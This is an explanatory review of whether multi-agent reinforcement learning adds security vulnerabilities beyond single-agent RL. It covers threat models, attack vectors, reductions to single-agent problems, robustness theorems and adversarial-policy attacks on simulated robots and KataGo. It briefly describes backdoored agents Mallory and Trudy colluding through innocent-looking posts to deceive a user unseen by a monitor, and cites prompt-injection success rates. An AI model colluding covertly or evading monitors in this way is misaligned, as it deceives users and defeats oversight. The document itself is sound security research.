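# Do Multi-Agent Systems Add Vulnerabilities Beyond Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning, and How Can the Difference Be Measured?

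## What does it mean to say that multi-agent systems have extra vulnerabilities?

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. A single-agent system has one learner in an environment, while a multi-agent system has several, which may be teammates, rivals or agents with partly shared interests. Researchers have applied these methods to board games, video games, driving and the management of power networks. They have also found ways to make the trained agents fail, sometimes by changing the input too slightly for a person to notice. Security researchers often say that several agents together have vulnerabilities that a single agent does not. This claim can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

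### One robot, with one policy or four

A *policy* is the rule that turns what an agent observes into its next action; today it is usually a neural network. The *return* is the total reward the agent collects over a run, often with later rewards discounted. *SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023), a survey of attacks on multi-agent reinforcement learning, uses the standard definition of the single-agent problem as a *Markov decision process* with four parts, (S, A, T, R). S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions open to the agent. T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action, and R gives the reward. "Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the present state and action.

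A *Markov game*, also known as a stochastic game, has a set of agents instead of one. Each agent has its own actions and reward. The agents act simultaneously, and the transition function T depends on their joint action, so no single agent's action determines the probabilities of the next state. The game is cooperative if the agents' rewards are identical and competitive if their rewards are opposed, and many games fall in between.

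Suppose a four-legged robot has two motors in each leg and earns a reward for every centimetre it walks forward. If one policy receives every sensor reading and sets all eight motors, the problem is a Markov decision process. The same task becomes a Markov game with a shared reward if four policies control the robot, each setting the two motors in one leg. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts the agents in a group of language models as the separately addressable participants whose outputs affect one another, whether or not the same model runs them all. By that test, the robot's four policies would be four agents even if they were exact copies of one network.

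The security of the four-policy robot depends a good deal on whether each leg's policy receives all the sensor readings or only those from its own leg, and on whether the policies send one another messages. Engineers often train such policies together on one computer and then run them separately, so the robot can be a single system during training but four systems when deployed.

### Attackers and their budgets

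A *threat model* describes the attacker. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, expect it to specify who would attack and why, with what capabilities, and which guarantees the system should still give. For learned policies, Standen and colleagues add the attacker's knowledge, which ranges from the full inner workings of the network ("white-box") through more limited information ("black-box") to nothing. They also distinguish attackers by whether they want any change in behaviour, a particular action, arrival at a particular state, or a lower reward for the victim.

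The *attack budget* is the limit on the attacker's power. The survey breaks it into magnitude (how far the attacker can alter a value), tempo (when it strikes) and scope (which values it can reach). In a complete threat model for the robot, the attacker might have a copy of the network, be able to shift one joint reading by up to five degrees on one step in ten, and want the robot to fall. With several agents, the budget may instead count the agents under the attacker's control. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point to a convention in computer security of treating all compromised machines as one colluding adversary. By that convention, an attacker who controls two legs is a single opponent with four motors, which is much worse than two unrelated faults.

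Attacks also differ in when they happen. An attack on a trained agent leaves its policy unchanged but alters the policy's inputs, what happens to its commands, or the situations it encounters, for example by giving the agent a false tilt reading while it walks. An attack on training, or *poisoning*, corrupts the data, rewards or interactions from which the agent learns. If an attacker adds a reward for dragging the left hind leg, the agent still limps after the attacker stops interfering. Standen and colleagues limit their survey to attacks on trained agents, but they note that the two kinds overlap when engineers let a deployed agent keep learning from its encounters with a live attacker, who then supplies part of its training data.

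### The claim as its proponents make it

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that security in multi-agent systems is "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. This can happen, they say, because agents hold different private information, networks of agents amplify small disturbances, a composed system can show agency of its own, and attackers can exploit the shared state that lets agents coordinate. They conclude that some threats "cannot be addressed by securing individual agents in isolation". In their example, two agents, Mallory and Trudy, post on a message board monitored by an overseer. Each has a hidden backdoor, and they use innocent-looking posts to secretly arrange to deceive a human user.

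Monitoring would miss the threat from Mallory and Trudy, since an overseer can read every post and notice nothing. But they aren't a good example of safe agents that become unsafe together, because both carry a backdoor from the start. Yang and colleagues cite closer examples, including harmless prompt fragments that do harm once a system combines them. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say that their list covers threats that the structure of multi-agent systems allows, including many not yet widely observed in practice.

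Their claim of non-compositionality also compares a group with its own members, whereas most readers would take "extra vulnerability" to compare a group with one agent that does the whole job. For example, each leg's policy may pass every test on its own while the assembled robot falls when lightly pushed, but a robot with a single policy might fall just as easily.

Shorter statements tend to combine several ideas. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) says that multi-agent systems are open to the same attacks as single agents and to new classes of attack. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) says that interaction changes both the attack surface (all the points at which an attacker can influence the system) and the nature of failure. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) says that such systems "amplify earlier vulnerabilities and add new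 layers". It cites earlier work in which attacks that exploit trust and communication between agents succeeded 82.4% of the time, against 41% for direct prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in a language model's input. These figures compare two routes of attack and don't show how a single agent doing the same work would have fared.

### Three readings of the claim

On the *new channel* reading, the attacker has a route of influence that a single-agent system lacks. On the *greater loss* reading, the same attack budget does more damage to a multi-agent system than to a single-agent system doing the same task. On the *defence gap* reading, a defence that protects a single agent protects several agents less well. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* defines the field as covering threats that "emerge or are amplified" through interaction, which combines the first two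 readings. The remark about securing agents in isolation comes close to the defence gap reading.

The robot shows that the readings can disagree, because a system can have an extra attack channel and still lose less when attacked (the figures are invented). Suppose that the four policies exchange short messages over a cable, and that the attacker may overwrite one number at each step. The cable is a new channel because the robot with one policy has no equivalent. Suppose also that each leg relies on its own sensors and uses the messages only for small timing corrections. The worst false message then reduces the robot's distance by a tenth. The worst false sensor value reduces it by a fifth, because it directly misleads only one leg. In the robot with one policy, every motor command depends on every sensor, and one false value reduces the distance by half.

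Suppose instead that there is no cable and the attacker jams the two motors of one leg. This is possible on either robot, so there is no new channel. The single policy receives the angles of all four legs and, if its training included enough stumbles, shifts the weight onto the other three. Policies that receive only their own leg's angles keep using the old gait, and the robot falls. The same attack therefore causes a greater loss when each leg has its own policy. There need not be a defence gap either, since a steel cover over the motors would protect both robots equally well.

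A defence gap can also appear by itself, when two robots are equally vulnerable before a defence but not after it. For example, the same false sensor readings might halve the distance both robots travel, and engineers might then retrain both with false readings mixed in. The single policy can learn to discount one leg's reading when it does not fit the readings from the other three. A policy that receives only one leg's sensors has much less to check a reading against, so the retraining helps it little.

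Each reading therefore needs different evidence. One working attack can show that a new channel exists. Showing greater loss requires comparing single-agent and multi-agent systems on the same task with the same budget. Showing a defence gap requires making that comparison both with and without the defence.

Yang and colleagues classify effects in language-model agents in a similar way. They call an effect inherited if it stays largely the same when the interaction is removed, and amplified if interaction makes it more likely or worse. A composition-induced effect appears only when agents or steps combine. A structurally multi-agent effect concerns a relation between agents, such as collusion, and has no single-agent version. Amplification is close to greater loss. Composition and collusion are closest to the new channel, though collusion is perhaps less a route for an attacker than a harm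 that one agent cannot do alone. Yang and colleagues warn that a failure in a group does not prove that interaction caused it. In their audit of 44 works that evaluate the security of such groups, 21 tested for inherited or amplified effects, but only six of those checked by also running the attack on a single participant. They also observe that interaction can lower the risk, as it did for the false sensor reading above.

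### Which attacks does a single agent share?

The fullest sorting of attacks on trained agents is still the one by Standen and colleagues, who narrowed 350 papers down to 57 and found five *attack vectors*, or means of attack. On the robot they look like this:

| Attack vector | What the attacker does to the four-policy robot | Does the one-policy robot share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Action perturbation | Changes a motor command after a policy has issued it | Yes |
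| Observation perturbation | Falsifies a sensor reading and leaves the body's true position alone | Yes |
| Communication perturbation | Alters a message on its way from one leg's policy to another's | No, unless signals inside the network count as messages |
| Malicious communication | Sends a new message of its own, for instance from a captured leg | Only if the policy accepts messages from outside |
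| Natural adversarial example | Acts within the rules of the environment, for instance by steering a second robot into the way | Yes, whenever something else can act nearby |

Attacks that perturb actions or observations use channels that single-agent systems also have. The action attacks in the survey target ordinary single-agent algorithms, mostly in simulated robotics. Such attacks could still do more damage to four policies than to one, but that would be a greater loss through an existing channel rather than a new channel. Standen and colleagues don't settle whether this happens. They suspect that an attack on one agent can cascade through a team, and they list measuring that effect as a problem for future research.

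Messages between agents are the best candidate for a new channel of attack, but they are not fully separate from observations and actions. The survey points out that an incoming message may be part of the receiver's observation and an outgoing one part of the sender's action, so an attack on communication overlaps with attacks on both. It also describes CommNet, in which agents exchange the intermediate outputs of their networks so much and so often that all the agents have to run centrally. Whether such signals are messages or internal signals of one large policy is partly a matter of definition. For the robot, the practical question is whether they travel along a cable that an attacker can reach.

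A message channel can also loosen the limits on how much an attacker can change. Someone who tampers with a camera image has to keep the change small or a person may notice, but people often cannot read the messages that learning agents develop, so Standen and colleagues expect that the usual limits on the size and location of changes may not apply. A fair comparison would have to define how large a change to a message is equivalent to a given change to an image. In the January 2023 version of their survey, they found only two papers on altered messages and two on malicious ones. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) proposes ways to choose which agent and which message to attack, and when, and reports more effective attacks in half of the thirty scenarios tested.

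Natural adversarial examples need the least access of the five vectors, since the attacker only has to be able to act in the victim's environment. The best-known kind is the *adversarial policy*, behaviour that an attacker trains into another agent to make the victim fail. Standen and colleagues call this vector the most feasible of the five but also the most difficult and the least effective. People who speak of multi-agent vulnerability may mean that a team of agents is a weaker victim than a single agent, or that other agents in the environment put a victim at risk. For example, a robot controlled by one policy that meets a hostile robot in a field is a single-agent system in a two-agent environment. Splitting the robot's control among four policies would test the first meaning, while adding the opponent tests the second.

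The survey also records which mathematical models can represent each attack vector. A plain Markov decision process can represent none of them because it contains no adversary, although most papers on attacks against single agents use it anyway. Extended versions add an adversary with a defined power, such as replacing the agent's action with a certain probability or altering the state the agent perceives. These versions can represent perturbed actions and perturbed observations. Malicious communication and natural adversarial examples require a game with several agents, which seems to support the view that other agents introduce new vulnerabilities.

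The opposing view is that other agents are part of the victim's environment, because the victim observes their moves as changes of state, just as it would observe the effect of a gust of wind. On this view, adding agents makes the environment harder, perhaps much harder, but doesn't add a new kind of vulnerability.

In *Why multi-agent safety is important*, a forum post supporting the claim, Akbir argues that it is a mistake to treat other agents as part of the environment. His example is a child who gets wet in a playground and needs to know whether the cause was rain or a new kid with a water gun, because nobody can change the rain but someone can talk to the kid. He also argues that other agents make it harder to train for robustness, since the engineer must search over their possible behaviours as well as over states of the world. Yet in a reply below the post he grants that learning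 agents find it very hard to distinguish other agents from their surroundings, and that the boundaries of an agent may not be clear. Standen and colleagues note that independent learners, which don't make this distinction, often do well anyway, even though the environment seems to each of them to keep changing as the others learn. Whether anything is lost by treating other agents as part of the environment is a mathematical question, and the answer depends largely on whether their behaviour stays fixed.

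## Can every multi-agent attack be rewritten as an attack on a single agent?

An attack through another agent can always be rewritten as a change to a single agent's environment if the other agent's behaviour stays fixed. The proof takes two lines of algebra. It does not show how large a change the other agent can cause, and it must be modified when agents learn, remember, or receive different information.

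### Folding the opponent into the environment

Take a Markov game with an opponent (agent 1) and a victim (agent 2). Let P(s′|s, a₁, a₂) be the probability that state s leads to state s′ when the two agents take actions a₁ and a₂. The opponent follows a fixed policy π₁(a₁|s), which gives the probability of each of its actions in each state. The victim does not choose a₁, so the dynamics it experiences are an average over what the opponent might do:

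P₁(s′|s, a₂) = Σ over a₁ of π₁(a₁|s) · P(s′|s, a₁, a₂)

Its expected reward averages in the same way:

R₁(s, a₂) = Σ over a₁ of π₁(a₁|s) · R(s, a₁, a₂)

Neither result depends on a₁ any more. The victim therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process with dynamics P₁ and rewards R₁.

Suppose a walking robot's step forward succeeds with probability 0.9 when a second robot stands aside and 0.2 when the second robot blocks the way. (These figures, like the others about robots below, are invented.) If the second robot blocks with probability q, the step succeeds with probability 0.9 − 0.7q. Blocking with probability 3/7 therefore lowers the success rate to 0.6. A patch of mud could lower it by the same amount, and the walker's record of successes and failures would not show which was the cause.

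An opponent can never do more harm than an attacker who can rewrite the victim's dynamics and rewards at will. Each opponent policy produces one pair of dynamics and rewards, and such an attacker could choose that same pair or a worse one. The opponent can usually do much less. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of automated trading, where an attacker can place orders that appear in the victim's market data but cannot alter the record of anyone else's orders.

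*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) models falsified observations as a change to the victim's policy, so that the victim sees the true state but follows a worse policy.

### The same step from the attacker's side

The calculation also works in reverse, as when Gleave and colleagues freeze the victim and let the opponent learn. The victim's policy then becomes part of the opponent's environment, so the attack becomes a single-agent problem. In their threat model, the opponent can watch the victim act as often as it likes but cannot look inside its network, so it does not know the dynamics of its environment and has to learn by trial and error. They trained opponents this way to defeat simulated robots. They justify freezing the victim by citing standard practice in safety-critical systems, where engineers validate a model and then stop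 training it so that it develops no new faults.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proves a matching result for an attacker who falsifies a single agent's observations. The attacker's action is the false state it displays, and its reward is the negative of the victim's reward. Displaying a state outside the permitted set carries a penalty so large that the best attack never does it. If the victim is frozen, the attacker faces a Markov decision process. When that process is finite, it always has an optimal policy that uses neither randomness nor memory, and that policy is a strongest possible attack.

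The result extends to teams. In *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, Han, Su and colleagues (2022) give each team member its own attacker, then treat the attackers as a single attacker that chooses every member's false observation at once. Finding the worst attack on a team with fixed policies is therefore a single-agent problem, although the number of combinations to search grows quickly with team size.

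### What a robustness guarantee covers

A *robust Markov decision process* is a single-agent problem in which an opponent chooses the dynamics from a specified set, called the uncertainty set. Engineers use it to find a policy that does well under the worst dynamics in the set. Even if every multi-agent attack is a change of dynamics, such a policy is protected against other agents only if the set contains the dynamics that those agents can produce.

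Suppose engineers have guaranteed the walking robot's performance for any shift of up to 0.1 in the probability that a step succeeds. That might be enough for wind and worn motors. Since the probability is normally 0.9, the guarantee holds down to 0.8, which covers a rival that blocks at most one step in seven. A rival that blocks every step lowers the probability to 0.2, which is outside the guarantee. If the robot has to make five successful steps in a row to cross a gap, its chance of crossing is 59% with no interference, 33% at the edge of the guarantee, and about one in 3,000 against a rival that blocks every step.

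Enlarging the set until it includes 0.2 fixes this, but can make the guarantee far too pessimistic. Suppose the robot can pass through a gap on the left or one on the right, and the rival can block only one of them. An uncertainty set that treats each action separately allows both gaps to be blocked at once, so the best guarantee is 0.2. But if the robot picks a gap by tossing a coin, it gets through with probability 0.55 wherever the real rival stands.

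An exact answer requires a set containing only the dynamics that the rival's policies can produce. To define that set, an engineer must already have a model of the rival, including what it can reach, what it can see and which of its moves exclude others. The single-agent version of the problem is then correct, but the set's definition still contains all the information about the rival.

The idea also extends to several learning agents. *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL Using Curriculum Learning* (Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues, 2023) defines a *robust Markov game* with uncertainty sets for rewards, dynamics, observations and actions. Each agent maximises its return assuming the worst element of every set. The paper leaves open whether this general game always has an equilibrium. Its training method draws the errors at random from a truncated bell curve, which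 is a milder test than the worst case in the definition.

### When a team learns exactly as one agent would

An opponent is somebody else's agent. In a cooperative team, the several agents are themselves the victim, and here the argument for equivalence takes another form. Zhao, Rantala and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Local Observations for Robust Robot Learning*, compare the *policy gradient* of a single agent with that of a team. The policy gradient is the direction in which to adjust a policy's parameters so as to raise the expected return. They prove that the single agent's gradient equals the sum of the team members' gradients under four assumptions:

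- Every agent observes the full state.
- The single agent's policy factorises, meaning that it draws each part of its action independently once it has seen the state.
- Each team member's policy has the same mathematical form as the corresponding part of the single agent's policy.
- All agents share one reward and estimate the *advantage* in the same way. The advantage, A(s, a), is how much better an action turned out than the agent expected in that state.

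The proof uses the fact that the logarithm of a product is a sum. The single agent's gradient is the average of ∇ log π(a|s) · A(s, a). If π(a|s) is the product of the separate policies πᵢ(aᵢ|s), its logarithm splits into one term for each agent. Each term's gradient is multiplied by the same advantage, so its average is the gradient that agent would have computed for itself.

This means that four policies controlling the four-legged robot would learn just as one policy made of the same four parts would, provided each has its own parameters, receives every sensor reading and shares the reward. An attacker who falsified the shared readings would find the same weaknesses in both. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the fundamental difference between the two approaches is what the agents can observe.

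That conclusion is a little too strong, because a factorised policy cannot represent every joint policy. Independent draws cannot produce "both legs left or both legs right, at random", since the legs will sometimes go in opposite directions. The proposition also covers only the plain gradient. Popular algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) limit how far one update can move a policy, and limiting the joint policy is different from limiting each part separately. Two systems with equal gradients can therefore still learn different policies.

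### Different false observations for different agents

The equivalence for teams assumes that all agents see the same true state, so an attacker can break it by showing them different false states. Zhang and colleagues defined the single-agent version of this problem, the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. In it, an attacker replaces the true state s that the agent would see with a false state ν(s) from a permitted set, usually of states close to s. The agent chooses its action based on ν(s), but the environment still transitions from s.

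In the *state-adversarial Markov game* of Han and colleagues, each agent has its own attacker and its own set of states that the attacker may show it. When the true state is s₁, for example, agent 1 may see s₁ or s₂ while agent 2 may see s₁ or s₃. Han and colleagues argue that single-agent methods cannot handle this, because a single agent has only one observation at each step. The attackers also adapt to whatever policy the team adopts. If they followed a fixed rule, the game would become a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of teams with partial information.

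They prove in two theorems that the usual kinds of solution do not always exist. There may be no team policy that is best under the worst attack from every starting state. There may also be no robust Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies where, from every starting state, no agent can gain and no attacker can do more damage by deviating alone.

The counterexample for optimal policies has two agents, two actions and two states. In state 1 the team earns a reward of 1 if the agents choose the same action, and in state 2 if they choose different actions. Choosing the same action always moves them to the other state, while choosing different actions keeps them where they are. The attackers can make either state look like the other. Rewards lose 1% of their value with each step of delay, so a reward at every step is worth 100 in total. Under the worst attack, the returns are:

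| What the team does | Starting in state 1 | Starting in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches in state 1 and differs in state 2, which is best without an attacker | 0 | 0 |
| Always differs | 0 | 100 |
| Always matches | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| Tosses coins | 50 | 50 |

No policy that relies only on the current observation can be best in both columns. To earn 100 from state 2, the agents must choose different actions there whatever they see. Since the attackers can make state 2 look like state 1, the agents must also choose different actions when they see state 1, and then they earn nothing when they really are in state 1.

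Zhang and colleagues had proved two years earlier that a single agent under attack may also have no optimal policy of this kind, so the weakness is not specific to teams. Their example has three states and two actions. The first action is rewarded in state 1, and the second in states 2 and 3. Under attack, the policy that is best without an attacker falls from 100 to 0 in every state. A random policy earns 50 everywhere, while always taking the second action earns 0 from state 1 and 100 from the others, so no policy is best from every starting state. They also show that the best deterministic policy under attack can be worse than a random one, which never happens in an ordinary Markov decision process.

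The two-agent counterexample becomes a single-agent problem with the same table if the pair is replaced with one agent whose two actions are "match" and "differ". The attackers in the example show both agents the same false state, so the example doesn't depend on showing them different ones. The same replacement works for the counterexample on equilibria, so neither non-existence theorem is evidence that teams have an extra vulnerability.

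An attack can also do little damage even when no perfect solution exists. In the equilibrium counterexample, matching in state 1 keeps the team in state 1, and matching in state 2 moves it to state 1. The team should always match if it starts in state 1 and always differ if it starts in state 2, and each choice earns 100 from its own starting state. These requirements conflict, so no equilibrium satisfies both. But a team that always matches still earns 99 when it starts in state 2, because it loses only the first reward.

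Han and colleagues use a weaker goal that always has a solution when the numbers of states and actions are finite. They weight each starting state by its probability and look for the policy with the highest average return under the worst attack. If the game in the table always starts in state 2, the best policy is to always differ. If both starting states are equally likely, the last three rows all average 50.

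They also trained teams to withstand these attacks. They tested them on a simulated task where three agents cover three landmarks and scores nearer zero are better. A standard method called MADDPG scored about −389 without interference, −488 with random errors in the observations and −538 with trained attackers. Their method scored −390 with random errors and −401 with trained attackers. The attackers had trained against their method's agents and not against MADDPG's, so attackers trained against MADDPG might have lowered its score further. None of the comparison systems was a single controller doing the same task, so the scores do not show whether using a team made the attacks more damaging.

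For a single agent, Zhang and colleagues also show that the loss from an attack is at most a constant times the largest change that a permitted false state can cause in the agent's action probabilities. With the discount used above, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest reward, whereas the whole return is at most 100 times the largest reward. The bound is therefore informative only if false states shift those probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. In a team whose members act independently, the members' small shifts can add up, so four legs that each receive a slightly false state may use up four times as much of this margin as one. The same problem arises for a single policy that sets its motors independently.

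Different false observations matter when the members of a team cannot compare what they see, as when each of four legs is controlled by an agent that receives only that leg's sensor readings. Even then, the attack can be described as an attack on a single agent that receives all four legs' readings as one long observation. However, the team cannot defend itself by checking the readings against one another, as a single agent could.

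### Opponents that learn or remember

The averaging formula assumed that the opponent's behaviour depends only on the current state. In the example of the robot with two gaps, suppose that the rival always guards the gap the robot used last. If the robot picks gaps by coin toss, each one works 55% of the time, so a model of its environment that ignores the past will rate them equally. But a robot that alternates gets through 90% of the time, and one that keeps using the same gap gets through only 20%.

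The usual fix is to add the missing information to the state. Once the state includes the last gap used, the robot again faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The same fix handles an opponent that is still learning if the state also includes its network's parameters and any other memory it uses for learning. This works in theory, but the state may then contain millions of numbers that the victim cannot see. The victim's actions also influence what the opponent learns, and therefore how it will behave much later. Agrawal and colleagues note that calculations of one agent's best robust value treat the other agents' policies as stationary, although in practice all of them are changing.

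A worst-case guarantee can avoid this difficulty, but a record of good performance against one fixed opponent cannot. Whatever the opponent has learned or remembers, at each step it chooses among its available actions with some probabilities, so the resulting dynamics are a weighted average of the dynamics those actions produce. If the uncertainty set contains all such averages and the dynamics are allowed to change at every step, the guarantee covers opponents that learn and remember.

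Memory gives an attacker no advantage against a frozen victim without memory, provided the attacker can see the full state. The attacker then faces a Markov decision process, in which the best memoryless policy does as well as any other policy. Zhang and colleagues left to future work the formal analysis of attackers whose policies change over time or depend on the past. Cases in which the victim itself remembers or learns are harder.

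A victim's memory can be a good defence. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) restates the single-agent result as saying that there may be no optimal *stationary* policy, one that applies the same rule at every step. In the game in the table, a team that sees its rewards can do much better by remembering them. The agents match on the first step, then use the reward to work out which state they were in and therefore which state they are in now. From then on they can ignore the false observations and earn every reward. Their return is 100 from state 1 and 99 from state 2, even though the attacker seemed to force a choice between 0 and 50. However, many deployed agents receive no rewards, and in most environments a single reward reveals much less.

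### Games with several equilibria

Treating another agent as part of the environment requires knowing which policy that agent follows. This matters less in a two-player game with strictly opposed rewards, because every equilibrium gives the victim the same value, and an equilibrium policy guarantees the victim at least that value against any opponent. Games with shared or mixed interests don't provide this guarantee. Gleave and colleagues restricted their study to opposed rewards partly because even an optimal policy may be exploitable in a collaborative game such as driving.

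Two robots that meet in a corridor can both keep left or both keep right. Either convention is an equilibrium, and each turns the game into a different single-agent problem, in which one side is safe and the other leads to a collision. A robot trained under one convention can fail when it meets a competent partner trained under the other. A measurement of how much harm an attack does therefore depends on which of the two single-agent problems the researcher treats as the normal case.

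An attacker can also cause damage that outlasts the attack by moving agents from a better equilibrium to a worse one. Suppose two robots earn 4 points each if they lift a crate together, a robot that works alone earns 3, and one that tries to lift the crate without help earns nothing. Trying to lift the crate earns more on average than working alone only if the partner turns up more than three-quarters of the time. An attacker jams the robots often enough that they turn up less than that, both learn to work alone, and the attacker leaves. Neither robot can now do better by changing its behavior on its own, since lifting alone earns nothing. If only one of the robots had been learning, its partner would have gone back to the crate once the jamming stopped, and the learner could have learned to lift again.

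A defender of the reduction can correctly answer that single-agent learners also get stuck on mediocre policies. But a single controller of both robots could escape by trying the two lifts together, while two independent learners have to happen to try lifting at the same moment often enough to learn from it.

### A team as one agent with fewer options

The most general reply to these difficulties is that a cooperative team is a single agent with a restricted class of policies. Each part of its action can depend on only some of the observations, and the parts may be unable to coordinate their random choices. On this view, every multi-agent vulnerability is a vulnerability of a single agent with such restrictions.

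The reply is mathematically sound. A single controller that receives all the team's observations can imitate any team by controlling each motor using only what the corresponding team member would have seen. The best single controller therefore does at least as well as the best team under any given set of attacks. But a team may do worse than that controller under the same attack, and it is easy to construct a case in which it does.

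Suppose that a robot's front and back halves must both step to the left or both step to the right, and that a rival guards one side without knowing which the robot will choose. Without the rival, the robot succeeds every time by always going left, whether it has one controller or a separate controller for each half. With the rival present, a single controller can toss one coin for the whole robot and succeed half the time. Two controllers that cannot communicate must each toss their own coin, so both halves step to the unguarded side only a quarter of the time, whichever side the rival guards. No other pair of independent policies can guarantee more.

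The difference in this example comes from the factorised policy that Zhao and colleagues assumed for both sides of their comparison. It does not come from what the two halves observe, since both may see the full state. A single controller loses the advantage if its designers make it draw each motor command independently, as they often do. A team can regain the advantage by sharing a stream of random numbers, but it must then keep the stream secret, because an attacker who reads it knows where the robot will step.

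Restrictions can also protect a system. A leg that never receives the other legs' readings cannot be misled by them. Zhao and colleagues model a network of agents in which each agent's next state depends only on its own action and the states of its neighbours. Changing states and actions more than κ links away then alters an agent's expected return by at most c·ρ^(κ+1), where c is a constant and ρ is less than 1. In general, this is guaranteed only with ρ equal to the discount factor. If the discount factor is 0.99, the limit at five links is only 6% below c, so distance gives real protection only where influence fades faster than that.

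An ideal single controller would ignore misleading readings without being forced to, but training does not always produce such a controller. In robot trials, Zhao's group found that separate controllers with local observations withstood a disabled arm better than a central controller did. The inequality between the best single controller and the best team therefore does not predict which of two trained systems will lose more under attack.

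## What can an opponent achieve by its behaviour alone?

An attacker who controls only another agent's actions can make a well-trained agent lose most of its games. Researchers have shown this against simulated robots and against Go programs that play far better than any human. More recently, they have shown it with attackers that are bystanders and take no part in the victim's task. Most of these experiments attack a single agent, so they don't show whether a team would be more vulnerable.

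### Winning without standing up

The threat model comes from 2019 experiments by Gleave and colleagues. They took four two-player games, and players already trained on them, from earlier work by Bansal and colleagues. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a football penalty between a kicker and a goalkeeper. In Sumo Humans, a player wins by staying on its feet after the other has fallen, and Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots. Each player senses its own joints and the positions of the other player's joints.

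The victims had learned by *self-play*, which here meant practising against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. They had practised for 680 million to 1,360 million timesteps (one action each). The attackers practised for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as many, against a victim that no longer learned. The attackers received a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing, with no bonus for behaving oddly.

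In You Shall Not Pass, the trained attacker won 86% of games as the blocker, whereas a normal blocker won 47%. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, yet the runner fell over without being touched. The attackers in Kick and Defend did not stand up either. In Sumo Humans, where falling loses the game, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than the best normal opponents did.

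### What each control showed

The attacker might have won by confusing the runner or by physically getting in its way. To test these explanations, Gleave and colleagues ran the same attacker against a "masked" runner, whose reading of its opponent's position stayed fixed at a typical starting value. The masked runner won 99% of games, so the attack worked through what the runner saw, and physical obstruction contributed almost nothing. Ignoring the opponent protected the runner from this attack but made it much easier for a normal blocker to stop. The normal blocker beat the masked runner in 78% of games, compared with 47% against the unmasked runner.

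Gleave and colleagues also tested whether any strange behaviour would have the same effect, using one opponent that moved at random and another that applied no force to its joints. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo, but between 30% and 50% in Kick and Defend. They conclude that most victims cope with unfamiliar opponents unless someone has optimised those opponents against them.

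You Shall Not Pass supports that conclusion well, because a limp blocker also ends up on the ground and the runner gets past it. Sumo is weaker evidence, because a robot that applies no force collapses and loses, so it could hardly have won however badly it confused the victim. In Kick and Defend, the kicker can miss regardless of what the goalkeeper does, so an attacker's win rate should be compared with a baseline of 30% to 50%, not zero.

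The researchers also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks. They fitted a statistical model to the activity recorded against a normal opponent, then used it to estimate how probable the activity was against other opponents. The trained attackers produced the least probable activity, but the activity against a random opponent was only slightly more probable. The random opponent almost never won in You Shall Not Pass, so unusual activity alone is not enough to make the runner lose.

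The attackers were much less successful in Sumo Ants than in Sumo Humans. Gleave and colleagues had expected this because other researchers had found that image classifiers are easier to fool when their inputs have more dimensions. An Ant's joint positions make up 15 of the numbers its opponent observes, compared with 24 for a humanoid. But a four-legged robot is also harder to topple than a two-legged one, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference comes from the extra numbers.

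The researchers also tried to repair the runner by training it against the attacker. The attacker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. Training against a mixture of the two reduced this loss, but the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48% before the retraining. The researchers then trained new attackers against each repaired runner, and these won at least as often as the first attacker had.

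The new attackers instead lay where the runner would trip over them. The defence may therefore have stopped the runner from falling when it saw a strange posture, but left it unable to step over an obstacle. Gleave and colleagues took this as a reason to try the same defence on a larger scale.

### Superhuman Go programs

The robots in these games were less capable than people, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this by attacking KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and compete to control more of it. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

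KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search explores possible continuations before each move. Search is measured in *visits* per move, and more visits make the program stronger.

The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training it had more information than the robot attackers, because it could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, though it could not read the network's weights. An untrained attacker would lose every game against the full program, so it trained first against early versions of KataGo and then against later ones with more search.

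A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first successful attack exploited this rule. KataGo passed too early, and the attacker then passed too and won on points under the computer rules that KataGo was set to use. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

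They then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness. This attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

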